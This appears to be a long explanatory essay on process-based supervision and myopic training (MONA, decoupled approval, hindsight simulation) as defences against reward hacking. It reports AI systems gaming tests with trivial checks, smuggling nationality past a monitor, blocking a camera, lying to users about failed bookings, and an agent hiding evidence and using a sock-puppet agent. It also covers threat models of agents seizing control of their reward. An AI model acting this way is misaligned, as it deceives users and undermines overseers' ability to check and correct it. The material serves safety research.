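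Evidence since 2022 supports the premise that AI systems game their measures, though mostly in small ways. In *Reducing Reward Hacking by Localizing Bad Behavior Instead of Penalizing It*, Hu, Ward and colleagues (2026) point out that developers' own documents describe reward hacking in recent frontier models, and that the hacks have become more varied and sophisticated as models have improved.

The premise about late outcomes is harder to dispute. Someone can find out within minutes whether a message persuaded its reader, but the long-term effects of a vaccine or a government policy take decades to appear. Ought warns that if developers can train only on quick results, AI will get better at persuading people and holding their attention sooner than at helping them plan.

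But if no results arrive in time to train the system, its evaluators can't use them to learn which steps work either. Ought compares process-based systems to the James Webb Space Telescope, which engineers expected to work because they understood its modules and the plan for deploying it. Those engineers could test many of the parts on the ground, though. Someone who judges 30-year forecasts can tell whether the reasoning looks careful, but has rarely been able to check how often careful-looking reasoning turns out to be right.

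### Judging steps in advance

Ought suggests a process for finding out whether iron supplements would help someone, in which a person could check each step. The system clarifies the question, searches for studies, and checks whether each one is relevant, randomised and reasonably free of bias. It then discards those that fail and summarises the rest. The system can also decide how to divide the work, because a person can judge that step too.

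Steps that are each sensible can still produce a bad review. Suppose the review involves six choices, such as how closely the participants must resemble the reader, and each has two defensible options. There are then 2⁶ = 64 possible reviews, and some may conclude that the supplements help while others conclude that they don't. An evaluator who approves each choice separately will approve whichever conclusion results. Ordinary mistakes also add up. If each of 50 steps has an independent 98% chance of being right, the chance that all of them are right is 36%. An evaluator can check the whole plan as a step of its own, but only if the plan is simple enough to understand.

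An agent can also fool the person or model that scores its steps. In the mathematics experiments, a learned scorer gave high marks to a model that replied "Thank you" instead of solving the problem. A person would notice that, but might miss something subtler. Hu and colleagues cite research in which models trained against a language-model judge learned to cheat too subtly for the judge to catch, or to trick the judge by impersonating it.

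The steps that someone reads in a system's output may not drive its behavior. In *The Talker Does Not Control The Doer (in Current AIs)* (2026), Eliezer Yudkowsky argues from experience with that summer's leading models that the part of an AI that talks to users doesn't seem to be in charge of the part that writes code. If that is right, a reassuring explanation is weak evidence of what the system will do next. Ought's answer was to build systems from small components, with little hidden computation or memory in which to conceal knowledge. In most language-model agents, by contrast, one large network produces every step.

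### Performance and lock-in

Ought acknowledged that its claim that process-based systems can compete was weak. Systems trained end to end had replaced more structured ones in image recognition and language processing, and nobody knew how to make the structured ones competitive again. In 2022, Ought still considered process-based systems ahead because most of the world's software used little machine learning. Since then, outcome training has driven much of the progress in reasoning and agents, with DeepSeek-R1 as the best-known example.

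In *The loss of control of AI*, a talk from March, Cohen (2026) extends the premise about gaming, arguing that an agent that maximises long-term reward has an incentive to secure complete control over that reward if it can confidently do so. This means blocking human control. Cohen names several solutions, including training agents to imitate people and training them myopically, but says they appear to unavoidably reduce capability. On this view the competitive premise is false, and Cohen suggests that international coordination will be needed to avoid a race to the bottom.

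Ought argued that outcome-based systems can become locked in. A developer can almost always improve a system on any single measure by training all of its parts together for that measure, but the parts then lose their separate meanings and the change becomes hard to reverse. Process-based systems might also become locked in if they included an evaluator that rejected any change that made a component's role less clear, though Ought admitted that this protection was narrower. A reader replied that people who maintain such systems would be under strong pressure to improve results, so they would have little reason to install that evaluator. The reader thought cost was a more promising reason for modular systems to win, since many robot makers could share one general vision network instead of each training their own.

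Outcome training has spread much as Ought feared, but developers may still be able to switch to supervising process. Ought expected people to switch for the most important uses if early advanced systems caused trouble, provided someone had worked out how to build process-based systems.

### Karnofsky's version

In 2022, Holden Karnofsky, then co-chief executive of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, proposed a version of process supervision that doesn't require small or transparent components. Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, misunderstood it at first, then worked out what it depends on through a long exchange with Karnofsky.

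In Byrnes's reconstruction, an AI might be working on a cheaper laser sensor for cars. It thinks privately, perhaps for five hours, in a closed environment with no access to people or the internet, and then prints a proposal for the next step. The step goes ahead and the cycle repeats. Every so often, people stop to audit a proposal. They compare it with alternatives, judge how good it looks without carrying it out, and train the AI on their verdict. The training update applies only to what the AI did since the end of the previous step and treats everything earlier as fixed.

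Byrnes thinks the safety of this scheme comes from where the update stops. Suppose an AI happens to gain some money or influence during a project, and this improves the result. Training on the result would reinforce the behaviour, and the AI might seek power more boldly each time. In Karnofsky's scheme, no training signal ever passes through a period in which the AI acted on the world and the consequences played out, so this kind of reinforcement can't occur. The same condition rules out adding up the auditors' scores over several steps. (Google DeepMind's MONA, from 2025, is a version of the same idea.)

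Byrnes accepts that the scheme solves this problem. But it still trains the AI to impress its auditors, and the explanations it gives them may gradually turn into manipulation or even disinformation. Karnofsky replies that making proposals look better than they are is not the sort of habit that leads to an AI takeover, and Byrnes tends to agree.

They disagree more about what the AI would come to want. Auditors care about long-term consequences, so an AI that predicts their verdicts well has to form expectations about those consequences. Byrnes expects it to develop some desires about those consequences too. As long as those desires help it propose steps that auditors like, training on each step alone will reinforce them. The desires might conflict with the auditors' wishes only once the AI had a chance to seize power, and by then a bad score would come too late.

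Good behaviour under supervision can't settle this question. In an example from Meinke (2026), *Alex Meinke's Shortform*, a model considers writing code that merely passes the tests, and does the job properly only because it decides that a grader would probably catch the shortcut. Karnofsky suggests that unintended goals may be less of a danger with process supervision than with outcome supervision. Byrnes thinks that is possible, but says it would show only that outcome supervision is even worse.

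#### What an auditor can't see

Byrnes also expects the scheme to greatly reduce performance once AI systems become very capable. He compares the AI to an employee who believes, before sending each email, that the world is about to end and that only the boss's opinion of the draft will matter. Unlike even a lazy employee, this one doesn't care at all what happens after the email goes out, so the project advances only if the boss can recognise which emails would advance it.

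Suppose an AI designing an aeroplane proposes asking the bolt supplier what temperature it uses to temper its steel. This might be the right question, but an auditor would need to know a lot about the design to see why. Byrnes imagines the auditor having to pick the one useful proposal out of a million similar-looking ones. An auditor who rejected 99% of the useless proposals would still approve about 10,000 of them, and an AI trained only for approval would have no incentive to choose the useful one over those.

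The AI could explain why it is seeking the information, but it could also use those explanations to manipulate the auditor. The auditor could investigate independently, but for some steps that would mean redoing much of the project.

Some good actions may not make sense to any human auditor. Byrnes's example is move 37 by the Go-playing program AlphaGo, a strong move that went against what human players had learned. Auditors who took their time and had help from other AI systems would approve more such actions, but Byrnes thinks they would still reject some.

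Byrnes takes seriously one way around the problem. If developers could build a very capable AI almost entirely by having it imitate human writing, it would already tend to propose sensible, human-like steps, and auditors would have fewer bad steps to catch. Byrnes doubts that imitation can produce an AI that capable, and he thinks that if it could, the AI's safety would come mostly from the imitation.

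### The dispute in late 2026

Christiano now considers the danger urgent. The Chinese news site 凤凰网, in *OpenAI新董事严厉警告* (2026), quotes his September statement that reinforcement learning could lead agents to undermine human control and cover their tracks in pursuit of goals related to reward, and that recent incidents showed this was more than a theoretical possibility. *'Sock puppets'* (Field, 2026) reports that Christiano and the neural-network pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, speaking together in Toronto in November, warned that training gives AI an incentive to get a high score without teaching it to genuinely help people, and that AI systems are learning to game the grading.

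Christiano's example came from a safety evaluation of Anthropic's Claude by the UK AI Security Institute. To complete a challenge, a Claude agent posted malicious code on the software-sharing site GitHub. It then hid the evidence and created a second agent that posed as a user to persuade the human maintainer to accept the code. Under Karnofsky's scheme, an auditor could have marked down each step before it happened. The example doesn't show that outcome rewards caused the behaviour, because the agent was taking a test and the account doesn't describe what its training had reinforced.

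The warning also counts against relying on human approval. It was aimed at reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate a model's answers, usually without seeing the consequences. Hinton's point was that producing answers people like is different from pursuing the goals they intended, and the same applies to producing steps people like. Gibbs (2026), in *Expert warns AI could create confusion to undermine governments*, reports Christiano's further warning that AI systems already adjust their behaviour to what an evaluator seems to be looking for.

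Defenders of current training methods can point to how well most models behave. Eight months before OpenAI's agents broke into another company's systems, Evan Hubinger of Anthropic judged in *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (evhub, 2025) that most language models of the time were "pretty well aligned", though he remained very worried about future ones.

Hu and colleagues propose a more technical defence that keeps rewarding outcomes but changes what a model learns from cheating. When a monitor detects a hack, their method, GRAFT, confines the resulting update to a separate set of parameters, which developers remove after training. In their experiments, removing these parameters could prevent even hacks the monitor was unable to detect, and the model still learned its task. They tested only small models and simple monitors.

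The more common approach is to reward success and deduct points when a monitor catches a violation. Baum (2026) argues in *Reward Optimization Favors Undetected Violations and Motivated Reasoning* that if breaking a rule still increases an agent's reward after the expected penalty, training can teach the agent to treat safety rules as obstacles rather than as evidence of what its designers want. More training may then make the agent better at avoiding detection. A better monitor helps, but Baum thinks it leaves developers in a contest where even one loss may be unacceptable.

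Christiano does not present process supervision as the answer. In *Paul Christiano*, an interview from 16 November (Patel, 2026), he says he expects better graders and fixes for reward hacking to help for the next few generations of models, but he thinks no single current approach has a better than even chance of keeping superintelligence under control.

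## Rewarding each step on foresight alone: myopic optimisation with non-myopic approval

In January 2025, Google DeepMind tested a version of Karnofsky's scheme called myopic optimisation with non-myopic approval (MONA). Training reinforces each action using only the reward for that step. That reward includes an overseer's approval, which is an estimate of how much the action will help later, made without seeing what the action leads to.

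### Where the foresight comes from

At step i, ordinary reinforcement learning pushes the agent towards the action that maximises

r(sᵢ, aᵢ) + E[γ·r(sᵢ₊₁, aᵢ₊₁) + γ²·r(sᵢ₊₂, aᵢ₊₂) + …],

where E[…] is the average over what might happen next. Farquhar and colleagues replace everything after the first term with the overseer's approval, so MONA maximises

rᴵ(sᵢ, aᵢ) + rᴬ(sᵢ, aᵢ).

Here rᴵ is the immediate reward, if the task gives one, and rᴬ is the approval. Both formulas contain a term for the future. In ordinary training, that term comes from rewards the agent later collects, so training reinforces any early action that raised them, even if nobody understands why it worked. In MONA, it comes from the overseer's opinion, so a clever plan gets no extra reward unless the overseer can see why it is useful.

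Approval can produce far-sighted behaviour on the line of squares, where one-step training with a reward of 1 at the goal taught only the last move. Suppose an overseer knows that each extra step from the goal makes a square worth 10% less. When the agent is three squares away, the overseer gives a step towards the goal an approval of 0.81 and a step away 0.66. The agent therefore moves towards the goal, although training never carries the final reward back to this move.

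The change to existing training code is small. Farquhar and colleagues cut each recorded run into one-step episodes, add the approval to each step's reward if the reward doesn't already include it, and then apply the usual learning algorithm. The approval can come from a hand-written rule, a person, a model trained on people's preferences or an AI judge given written principles. The agent may also explain its action before the overseer scores it, though this gives it more chance to mislead the overseer within that step.

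The same paper proves that if the approval equals the value of the next state under the best possible policy, MONA finds a policy that is optimal for the task's reward. It also proves that if the approval equals the next state's value under an expert's policy, the agent does at least as well as the expert from every state. Suppose an expert courier always takes the main road. An overseer who knows how long the expert would need from each point in town can see that a side street leads somewhere better. The agent then learns to take the side street, while an agent trained only to imitate the expert would stay on the main road.

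Both theorems are about optimality for the reward as written, not safety. If the best way to earn that reward is a hack, approval based on each action's true value under that reward would train the agent to hack. The protection depends on an overseer who estimates how useful each action is for what people actually want.

### What the agent no longer gains by controlling

The theorem about incentives uses the causal diagrams and control incentives described earlier. When a MONA agent chooses an action, it has a control incentive on

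- the state that the action immediately produces, and
- the immediate reward and the approval for that step.

An agent trained with myopic optimisation has no control incentive on any later state or reward. An agent trained in the ordinary way has a control incentive on every state and reward until the end of the episode.

The proof depends on which paths of arrows connect an action to the rewards that count towards it. In ordinary training, an action affects the next state, which affects the one after it, and so on to every later reward. All of those rewards count towards the action, so there is a path through each later state. In MONA, only the current step's rewards count, and no path leads back to them from anything that happens later.

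Farquhar and colleagues illustrate the difference with an agent trained to make money by operating a computer. The agent discovers that it can send fraudulent emails containing malicious code, but a scanner on outgoing traffic catches the code. Further training with a full horizon may teach the agent to disguise the code, because disguised code gets past the scanner and makes money. An agent trained with MONA gains nothing by disguising the code unless the overseer thinks the disguise is useful. This holds even if the overseer has never considered that trick.

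Even when the theorem holds, the agent still has an incentive to influence the approval itself, for instance by persuading a human rater that an action will turn out well. The theorem also assumes that the diagram is right. If the overseer waits to see what happens before scoring the action, the correct diagram has an arrow from later states to the approval, and the theorem no longer applies.

### Three tasks with identical rewards

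Farquhar and colleagues compared the two methods on three tasks they designed to make multi-step hacking possible. Both methods used the same step rewards, so better supervision can't explain the differences in behaviour. Unlike MONA, ordinary training also carried later rewards back to earlier actions.

| Task | What they trained | Runs per method | Ordinary training | MONA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
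| Write tests, then code | Gemini 1.5 Flash, a language model | 10 | Trivial tests and bad code | More varied tests and better code |
| Summarise a loan application, then decide | Gemini 1.5 Flash | 5 | Decisions based on nationality | Decisions not based on nationality |
| Push one box into a hole | A small neural network | 10 | Blocked the camera and pushed in two boxes | Pushed in one box |

#### Tests and code

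In the programming task, the agent first wrote ten tests for a simple Python problem. A second, fixed copy of Gemini 1.5 Flash scored each test on whether it was valid and correct, ignoring how much of the problem the tests covered. The agent then wrote code, and its reward was the share of its own tests that the code passed, minus a small penalty for length. The researchers also ran the code on separate, high-quality tests not used in training.

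After about 500 training steps, the ordinary agent was repeating one trivial test ten times. For a problem about sorting a list, it tested only a list that was already in order, and its code returned the input unchanged. The MONA agent called Python's sorting function. As training continued, the ordinary agent began writing code that returned a fixed value. It earned more measured reward than the MONA agent but did worse on the separate tests.

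The trivial tests were valid and correct, so the ordinary agent lost no reward at step one by writing them. This also means the MONA agent had no incentive to write thorough tests. It presumably wrote varied ones because the model already tended to, and one-step training did not discourage this. The result therefore shows that MONA preserved a good tendency, and it might have preserved a bad one too.

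The researchers had also told the model to act as a bad programmer, because it was already too good at such problems to improve. They report that without this instruction, ordinary training still taught the model the hack, while the MONA agent learned nothing new.

#### Loan decisions

For the loan task, Farquhar and colleagues invented applications in which the applicant's finances predicted the right decision 70% of the time and nationality predicted it every time. The agent first rewrote the application without the nationality, and a monitor penalised any reference to it. The agent then accepted or rejected the loan after reading only its own summary. A right decision scored +1 and a wrong one −1, so an agent that ignored nationality could average at most 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4.

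The ordinary agent scored well above 0.4, while the monitor's average penalty stayed below 0.002 on a scale from 0 to 1. The agent was passing on information about nationality in its summaries, in a form the monitor didn't recognise. To confirm this, the researchers changed only the nationality in each application. The ordinary agent's score fell sharply, but the MONA agent scored about 0.4 before and after the change.

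A mistake in one experiment suggests that the monitor's penalty didn't teach the agent to hide what it was doing. The researchers accidentally reversed the sign of the penalty, so the agent would have gained by mentioning nationality openly. It still passed the information on without openly mentioning nationality. The researchers think the model was already reluctant to discuss nationality before this training began, and that this limited which strategies it tried.

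They also tested whether the hack needed both steps by giving the agent's summaries to an untrained copy of the model. Early in training, the copy's decisions scored nearly as well as the agent's own, so the high scores came mostly from the summaries. Later the agent did much better than the copy, which suggests that the two steps had adapted to each other.

#### A blocked camera

The third task uses a four-by-four grid with two boxes and a hole. The episode ends when a camera detects a box entering the hole, or after 50 moves. The agent gets 1 point for each box it puts in the hole and loses 0.01 for each move. The designers want only one box in the hole, but the agent can block the camera's view with one box and then push both in. The second box earns as much as 100 moves lose, so within the 50-move limit this hack always scores higher than the intended behaviour if the agent can complete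 it.

In this task, approval was the value of each position for an agent that does what the designers want. With this approval, MONA produced an agent that behaved as intended, while ordinary training produced one that blocked the camera. The researchers then started MONA training from an agent that always blocked the camera, and in three trials the agent unlearned this behaviour. This rules out the explanation that MONA agents behave well only because they never come across the hack.

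Another language-model task gave inconclusive results. Two agents bid against each other in a series of auctions, and Farquhar and colleagues expected full-horizon training to teach them to take turns winning at very low prices. The agents tried several ways of coordinating but settled on ordinary competitive bidding, as they did under MONA. The researchers blame the complicated training set-up. Both language-model tasks in the table have only two steps, so all the evidence on longer runs comes from the grid.

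### Noisy approval and longer horizons

An overseer's estimates will contain errors, which Farquhar and colleagues imitated by adding random noise to the approval on the grid. They also varied the optimisation horizon. An agent with a horizon of M steps counts its rewards over the next M steps, plus the approval for the position it then reaches. A horizon of one step gives MONA, and a horizon as long as the episode gives ordinary reinforcement learning.

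With perfect approval, agents needed only a one-step horizon to behave as intended, and they blocked the camera more often with longer horizons. As the approval became noisier, agents with short horizons failed more often, and finishing the task required a longer horizon. Even with a lot of noise, some intermediate horizon gave good performance without hacking. With no approval, agents also needed a longer horizon, but they hacked less than agents with very noisy approval.

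In another version of the grid, the boxes were partly see-through, and the agent needed one, two or three of them to block the camera. The more boxes the hack required, the longer the horizon could be before hacking appeared. A designer can't use this to choose a horizon, because nobody knows how many steps an undiscovered hack will take.

A shorter horizon doesn't always mean less reward or fewer hacks, either. Farquhar and colleagues give an example with two paths in which a one-step agent ends with 91 points and a two-step agent with −91. Rewards of 1, −10 and 100 along the first path, and −1, 10 and −100 along the second, would produce this. The one-step agent compares 1 with −1 and takes the first path, while the two-step agent compares −9 with 9 and takes the second. A short-sighted agent can also carry out a long hack by accident if the first step scores well by itself. Farquhar and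 colleagues therefore can't prove that MONA rules out any particular class of hacks, though they argue that finding one by accident is much less likely than finding it by optimisation.

### When approval depends on results

An overseer who has trouble predicting what an action will lead to might prefer to try it and see what happens. A developer could let the agent take its step, have a fixed copy of a model finish the task, and use the resulting score as the approval. This looks safe because the agent's own later actions never affect the reward for that step.

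Farquhar and colleagues tried this in the loan task, and the hack returned. The agent learned to write summaries that led the unchanging model to take nationality into account without being told to. The causal path explains why:

summary → unchanging model's decision → score → approval for the summary.

The agent couldn't coordinate with its future self, but it could still exploit how the other model would respond. As with the success-counting labels used in mathematics, the current step's reward included credit for later effects.

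Farquhar and colleagues rank six ways of working out approval, from the safest to the least safe:

| How the overseer arrives at the approval | What can go wrong |
|---|---|
| Predicts whether the action would help the overseer finish the task personally | Good plans that the overseer couldn't carry out get no credit |
| Predicts how useful the action will be if the agent continues | Good plans that the overseer can't follow get no credit |
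| Asks a stronger predictor, such as a prediction market | The predictor may foresee a hack succeeding and forecast a high score without mentioning the hack |
| Finishes the task personally and looks at the score | The agent can nudge the overseer into completing a hack |
| Lets the agent finish the task in a simulator | The agent can use any hack that also works in the simulator |
| Uses the real final reward | This is ordinary reinforcement learning |

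They used the second method for the main experiments with language models and expect it to be the right choice in many cases. The failure in the loan task is an example of the fourth, with a model in the overseer's place. The order of the whole list is a judgement, since they didn't test all six. (Seeing simulated consequences can also help an evaluator resist flattery, so the later methods have some advantages.)

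### Approval for an action the agent didn't take

Even if the overseer never looks at results, the agent can have an incentive to tamper with the scoring if its action can interfere before the score arrives. *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval* (Uesato, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) proposed a way to remove this incentive. At every step, the agent draws two actions independently from its policy. It carries out the first and asks the overseer about the second. Training uses the overseer's answer to reinforce only the second action.

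Suppose an agent can work, which the overseer rates 1, or press a button, which the overseer rates 0. Pressing the button adds 5 to whatever score the agent receives next. If the agent is scored on the action it takes, working gets 1 and pressing gets 0 + 5 = 5, so even an agent trained one step at a time learns to press. With two separate draws, the scores are:

| Action the agent takes | Action it asks about | Score it receives |
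|---|---|---|
| Work | Work | 1 |
| Work | Press | 0 |
| Press | Work | 6 |
| Press | Press | 5 |

If the agent presses half the time, asking about work earns an average score of 3.5 and asking about the button earns 2.5. Work leads by 1 point, the same margin as in the overseer's opinion. The button still inflates the scores, but by the same amount for both questions, so training does not favour pressing.

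Uesato and colleagues prove this for policy-gradient training, provided that tampering adds the same amount to the score whatever the agent asks about. The average update is then the same as with no tampering. The overseer doesn't have to recognise the tampering or even know it is possible. In their experiments in a simulated 3D world, standard agents tampered with their feedback, while agents with decoupled approval avoided tampering and still performed the task well.

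The proof assumes that tampering raises every score equally, but persuasion may not. Suppose pressing the button makes the overseer like button-pressing, so that pressing adds 5 to the score only when the agent asks about pressing. Asking about work then always scores 1, while asking about pressing scores, on average, 5 times the fraction of the time that the agent presses the button. Once the agent presses more than a fifth of the time, training favours pressing even more.

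Farquhar and colleagues describe scoring by an unchanging model as conceptually related to decoupled approval, since both separate the feedback from part of the agent's own behaviour. In decoupled approval, the action evaluated is sampled separately from the action taken, so it can't have altered its own score unless the two happen to match. When an unchanging model finishes the task, by contrast, the evaluated action does affect what follows, and those effects determine its score.

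A developer could in principle combine MONA, which removes the incentive to prepare for later evaluations, with decoupling, which removes some of the incentive to corrupt the current one. Where time allows, the overseer could more simply score each proposal before the agent acts on it, as the auditors do in Karnofsky's scheme.

### A learned overseer in March 2026

Farquhar and colleagues could calculate good approval on the camera grid because they knew exactly which behaviour they wanted. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, by the independent researcher Nathan Heath, replaces this perfect overseer with one that learns from examples.

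The paper first confirms the original contrast using the data that Google DeepMind released. Ordinary training ended with reward hacking in 91.5% of cases and the intended behaviour in 7.7%. MONA with perfect approval ended with reward hacking in 0.0% of cases and the intended behaviour in 99.9%. This is a check of the published data, not a new replication, because the figures come from the original training runs.

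Heath's learned overseer consists of two simple classifiers. One predicts the probability that a move comes from a run with the intended behaviour, and the other predicts the probability that it comes from a run with the hack. The approval is the first probability minus the second. In the best run, the agent never hacked, but it showed the intended behaviour only 11.9% of the time.

The training runs were very short, from 768 to 3,072 steps, compared with about a million in the original experiments. The best one had 1,536 steps, enough for about 30 full-length episodes. Blocking the camera and then pushing in two boxes takes more skill than pushing in one, so an agent that usually fails at the easier task would rarely manage the hack. Heath acknowledges that the absence of hacking may only reflect how little the agent had learned. With more training, the agent might learn to do the task properly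 or to hack by exploiting mistakes in the classifiers. The experiments don't show which is more likely, and most settings had only one run.

The learned overseer also had the advantage that one of its classifiers learned from examples of the hack. Someone therefore had to know what the hack looked like, which MONA is supposed to make unnecessary. A harder test would be to train the overseer only on ordinary judgements of which moves seem useful, and then train an agent against it for the full million steps.

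### Objections to training one step at a time

MONA does not prevent hacks that need only one step, such as flattering a user or writing code that returns memorised test answers. Farquhar and colleagues argue that single-step hacks are usually easier to detect, and that developers can combine MONA with methods that improve the overseer's judgement. They call this argument pragmatic, and it weakens as agents become able to do more in one step.

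Designers therefore have to choose the step size carefully. A turn of conversation or a single request to a website is a natural unit, but the right size depends on the agent. Farquhar and colleagues say that a step should be smaller, by a safe margin, than any step in which the agent could do unacceptable harm. A step could be a long piece of work for a weak agent, but it might have to be very short for an agent far more capable than people, and nobody knows how short.

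MONA gives up good strategies that the overseer doesn't understand, as Byrnes warned Karnofsky's scheme would. AlphaGo's move 37 would have been difficult or impossible to learn this way. Farquhar and colleagues accept this loss only where developers can't trust the measure of success. In January 2025 they advised against using MONA for the systems of the time and recommended better monitoring first, except where even rare disguised failures would be intolerable. They argue that training against a weak monitor is like treating an infection with a weak antibiotic, because the failures that survive are the ones the monitor can't detect.

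Richard Ngo, who co-wrote the 2020 paper on decoupled approval, doubts that myopic training has much value for safety. Like Byrnes, Ngo argues that an agent trained one step at a time may still have to think many steps ahead to win approval. Some algebra supports this, because for any set of approval scores there is a reward that makes a full-horizon agent behave in the same way:

reward = approval for this action − γ × the highest approval available at the next step.

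In the complaint-sorting example, without discounting, the representative sample scored 0.6 at step one and the best score available afterwards was 0.7, so its converted reward is −0.1. The easy sample scored 0.5 and the best score afterwards was 1.0, so its converted reward is −0.5. Adding the second-step scores gives totals of 0.6 and 0.5, so the full-horizon agent also picks the representative sample. Since one-step and full-horizon training can favour the same behaviour, one-step training alone can't guarantee short-sighted thinking.

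The conversion is less useful than it looks because it requires knowing the best score available from every later position, and it makes the agent repeat the overseer's work of identifying which actions mattered. The equivalence also fails if the agent can tamper with its scores. An agent with a full horizon would try to reach a position where tampering is possible, while an agent trained one step at a time would have no reason to.

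A more serious difficulty is that, to train a highly capable agent, an overseer may have to predict its plans in so much detail that the plans can deceive the overseer. Suppose an agent writes a long report one paragraph at a time, and the finished report would mislead its readers. An overseer who scores the first paragraph by imagining the rest may find the imagined report convincing and approve. An overseer who imagines the rest only vaguely is harder to fool, but will miss the value of good plans that depend on detail. The loan experiment with the unchanging model shows a similar failure, except that a second model's actual decision replaces the overseer's imagination.

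Defenders of approval reply that its errors tend to be less dangerous than errors in a reward. A small mistake in a reward can make an extreme strategy the best one available, and full-horizon training will search for it. One-step training produces the same strategy only if the overseer favours each of its steps over the alternatives. This requirement is strong protection if the overseer's mistakes are unrelated, but much weaker if one mistaken belief, such as trust in a misleading explanation, affects the approval for every step.

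An agent may also have long-term aims that this training didn't give it. Farquhar and colleagues mention one possible source. If developers give a model a stable character, the model may pursue reward hacks that its reinforcement learning never encouraged. *Open Problems with Myopia* separates myopic training from myopic cognition, which concerns how the agent itself reasons. It warns that limiting the time an agent cares about can fail to stop it from deceiving its developers, even though such deception means giving up reward now to get something later.

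Training with MONA removed the agent's habit of blocking the camera, but the approval in that experiment scored blocking below the intended behaviour. If an aim never lowered the agent's approval during training, one-step training would have no signal to correct it.

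## Judging before or after the consequences are known

An agent trained with MONA can still raise its score by raising the overseer's expectations. A chatbot can do the same when people rate it at the end of a conversation. For example, someone who asks which laptop to buy rates the advice before the laptop arrives. If the chatbot overstates the battery life, the customer rates the advice higher because they expect a better laptop than the one they will receive. Training on such ratings rewards exaggeration as well as good advice.

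### Training on immediate satisfaction

In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained chatbots on positive and negative ratings from simulated users. In one task, the user asked for a booking, and the booking tool returned an error that the user couldn't see. Users tended to rate the chatbot badly if it mentioned the error. After training, the chatbot told users that the booking had succeeded, or tried to talk them out of the trip. The researchers then had another language model remove harmful conversations from the training data. The chatbot stopped lying but learned to discourage users from booking, which is harder to detect.

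In another task, some users wanted encouragement for harmful behaviour such as drug use. Even when only 2% of users would reward this, the chatbot learned to recognise and encourage them, while giving everyone else appropriate advice. Standard tests for flattery and toxicity often showed no change.

These conversations had only one or two turns, and the false booking confirmation earned its good rating immediately, so one-step training would have rewarded it too. Williams and colleagues also tried horizons of up to ten steps, but training became unstable and the chatbots behaved no worse.

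One of Williams and colleagues' tasks shows that a later rating can also mislead. Users who were unsure whether to try something harmful, such as smoking, could try it during the conversation and then rate the chatbot's later replies. The simulated experience was pleasant at first, so the chatbot learned to leave out the risks. These users had seen only an early consequence when they gave their ratings. Williams and colleagues call this set-up unrealistic.

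In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024), human evaluators had three minutes to judge an answer about a long story, or ten minutes to judge a program. Training the models on a stand-in for human ratings hardly improved their accuracy but raised the evaluators' approval rate by 6 to 14 percentage points. For incorrect programs, the approval rate rose from 29.6% to 47.9%.

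A re-examination by Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026), *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, has since weakened this evidence. It found that the reward model never saw the stories, and that training cut the stories so short that about 87% of the examples no longer contained enough information to answer the question. Without that information, a model can learn to sound right but can't learn to answer correctly. When Chandna and colleagues supplied the full stories, used a newer model and let it reason before answering, its accuracy rose from 49% to 72% and the reward hacking disappeared. The reward hacking also disappeared with the newer model when the stories were still cut short, although accuracy stayed close to chance.

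They corrected only one of the three original set-ups and did not repeat the human study. They don't dispute that training on human feedback creates an incentive to mislead, and say this has already happened in commercial systems trained on user ratings. The 2024 result is therefore better evidence about evaluators who lack the facts than about ordinary training.

### Foresight value and hindsight value

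*RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) proposes Reinforcement Learning from Hindsight Simulation, in which evaluators see the simulated consequences of a conversation before they rate it. A language model simulates the consequences because exposing real people to real ones would be slow and sometimes harmful.

Let z be the person's state of mind after the conversation, and s a possible state of the world, such as a television having the right resolution. U(s, z) is the utility the person can expect if the world is in state s and they act on z. Then

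foresight value = Σ b(s | z) · U(s, z)
hindsight value = Σ P(s) · U(s, z),

both summed over the possible states. Here b(s | z) is the probability that the person gives to s after the conversation, while P(s) comes from a separate model of the world. The conversation affects U in both formulas, because it influences what the person does next. But it affects the probabilities only in the foresight value, so a chatbot can raise that value just by making the person more optimistic.

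Suppose a customer needs a television with 8K resolution, and the listing for the only one in stock doesn't give its resolution. Televisions like it have 8K 20% of the time. Buying one with 8K is worth 1, buying one without it is worth −1, and buying nothing is worth 0. If the chatbot claims that the television has 8K, the customer is 95% sure of it. (The probabilities are made up.)

| What the chatbot does | What the customer does | Foresight value | Hindsight value |
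|---|---|---|---|
| Admits that the listing doesn't say | Buys nothing | 0 | 0 |
| Claims that the television has 8K | Buys it | 0.95 − 0.05 = 0.90 | 0.20 − 0.80 = −0.60 |

Immediate feedback rewards the false claim, and hindsight feedback penalises it.

This works only if the simulated outcome doesn't depend directly on what the chatbot told the customer. If the model that simulates the outcome is also given the conversation, it may treat the claim as fact and simulate the delivery of an 8K television. Its estimate would then move from 20% towards the customer's 95%, and the false claim would be rewarded again. Liang and colleagues suggest leaving the conversation out of that model's prompt. The simulated customer still reads the conversation and decides what to buy, but the outcome depends only on that decision and the product.

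They argue that the simulator need not be accurate, because the chatbot cannot influence the simulator's errors. But training can still exploit an existing error. If the simulator gave such televisions a 70% chance of having 8K, the false claim would be worth 0.70 − 0.30 = 0.40, and training would favour it.

### Advice on shopping, restaurants and courses

Liang and colleagues tested the method on product, restaurant and online course recommendations. In each task, the chatbot could see a table of three options with their prices and eight features, some of them unspecified. The language model Llama-3.1-70B played a customer who had one firm requirement and had to ask the chatbot about the features. The customer talked to two chatbots and chose the one that gave better service. The researchers used 10,000 of these choices per task to train smaller models, with 7 or 8 billion parameters. For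 some models, the customer chose right after the conversations, while for others it first learned whether the purchase met the requirement.

The true utility of a conversation is

- 0 if the customer chooses nothing,
- −1 if the chosen option doesn't meet the requirement, and
- the price of the cheapest suitable option divided by the price paid, if it does.

If two 8K televisions cost $1,438 and $1,860, buying the cheaper one scores 1 and buying the other scores 0.77. The table shows results for one of the smaller models on the shopping task, with satisfaction rescaled to run from −1 to 1.

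| When the simulated customer gave feedback | Satisfaction | True utility |
|---|---|---|
| Right after the conversation | 0.97 | −0.71 |
| After an outcome simulated by the larger model | 0.41 | 0.18 |
| After an outcome simulated by the chatbot's own model | 0.49 | 0.12 |

A satisfaction score of 0.97 equals about 4.9 out of 5. Yet an average utility of −0.71 is possible only if at least 71% of these customers bought something that failed their requirement. Hindsight training made the average positive, though still far below the maximum of 1. The last row supports the claim that a rough simulator is good enough, at least for this task. Immediate feedback also raised satisfaction and lowered utility for restaurants and courses.

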